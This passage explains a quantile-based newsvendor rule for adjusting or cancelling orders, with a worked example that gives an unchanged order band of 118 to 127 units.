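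A planner can also change the ordering rule instead of the forecast. In Van Belle and colleagues' simulation, the newsvendor adds units only if the order is below a lower quantile and cancels units only if it is above an upper quantile. Suppose a unit sells for 10 and costs 1.50, adding a unit costs an extra 0.375, and cancelling a unit costs 0.60. The lower quantile level is (10 − 1.5 − 0.375)/10 = 0.81 and the upper is (10 − 1.5 + 0.6)/10 = 0.91. If the latest forecast is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the rule leaves any existing order between 118 and 127 units unchanged.
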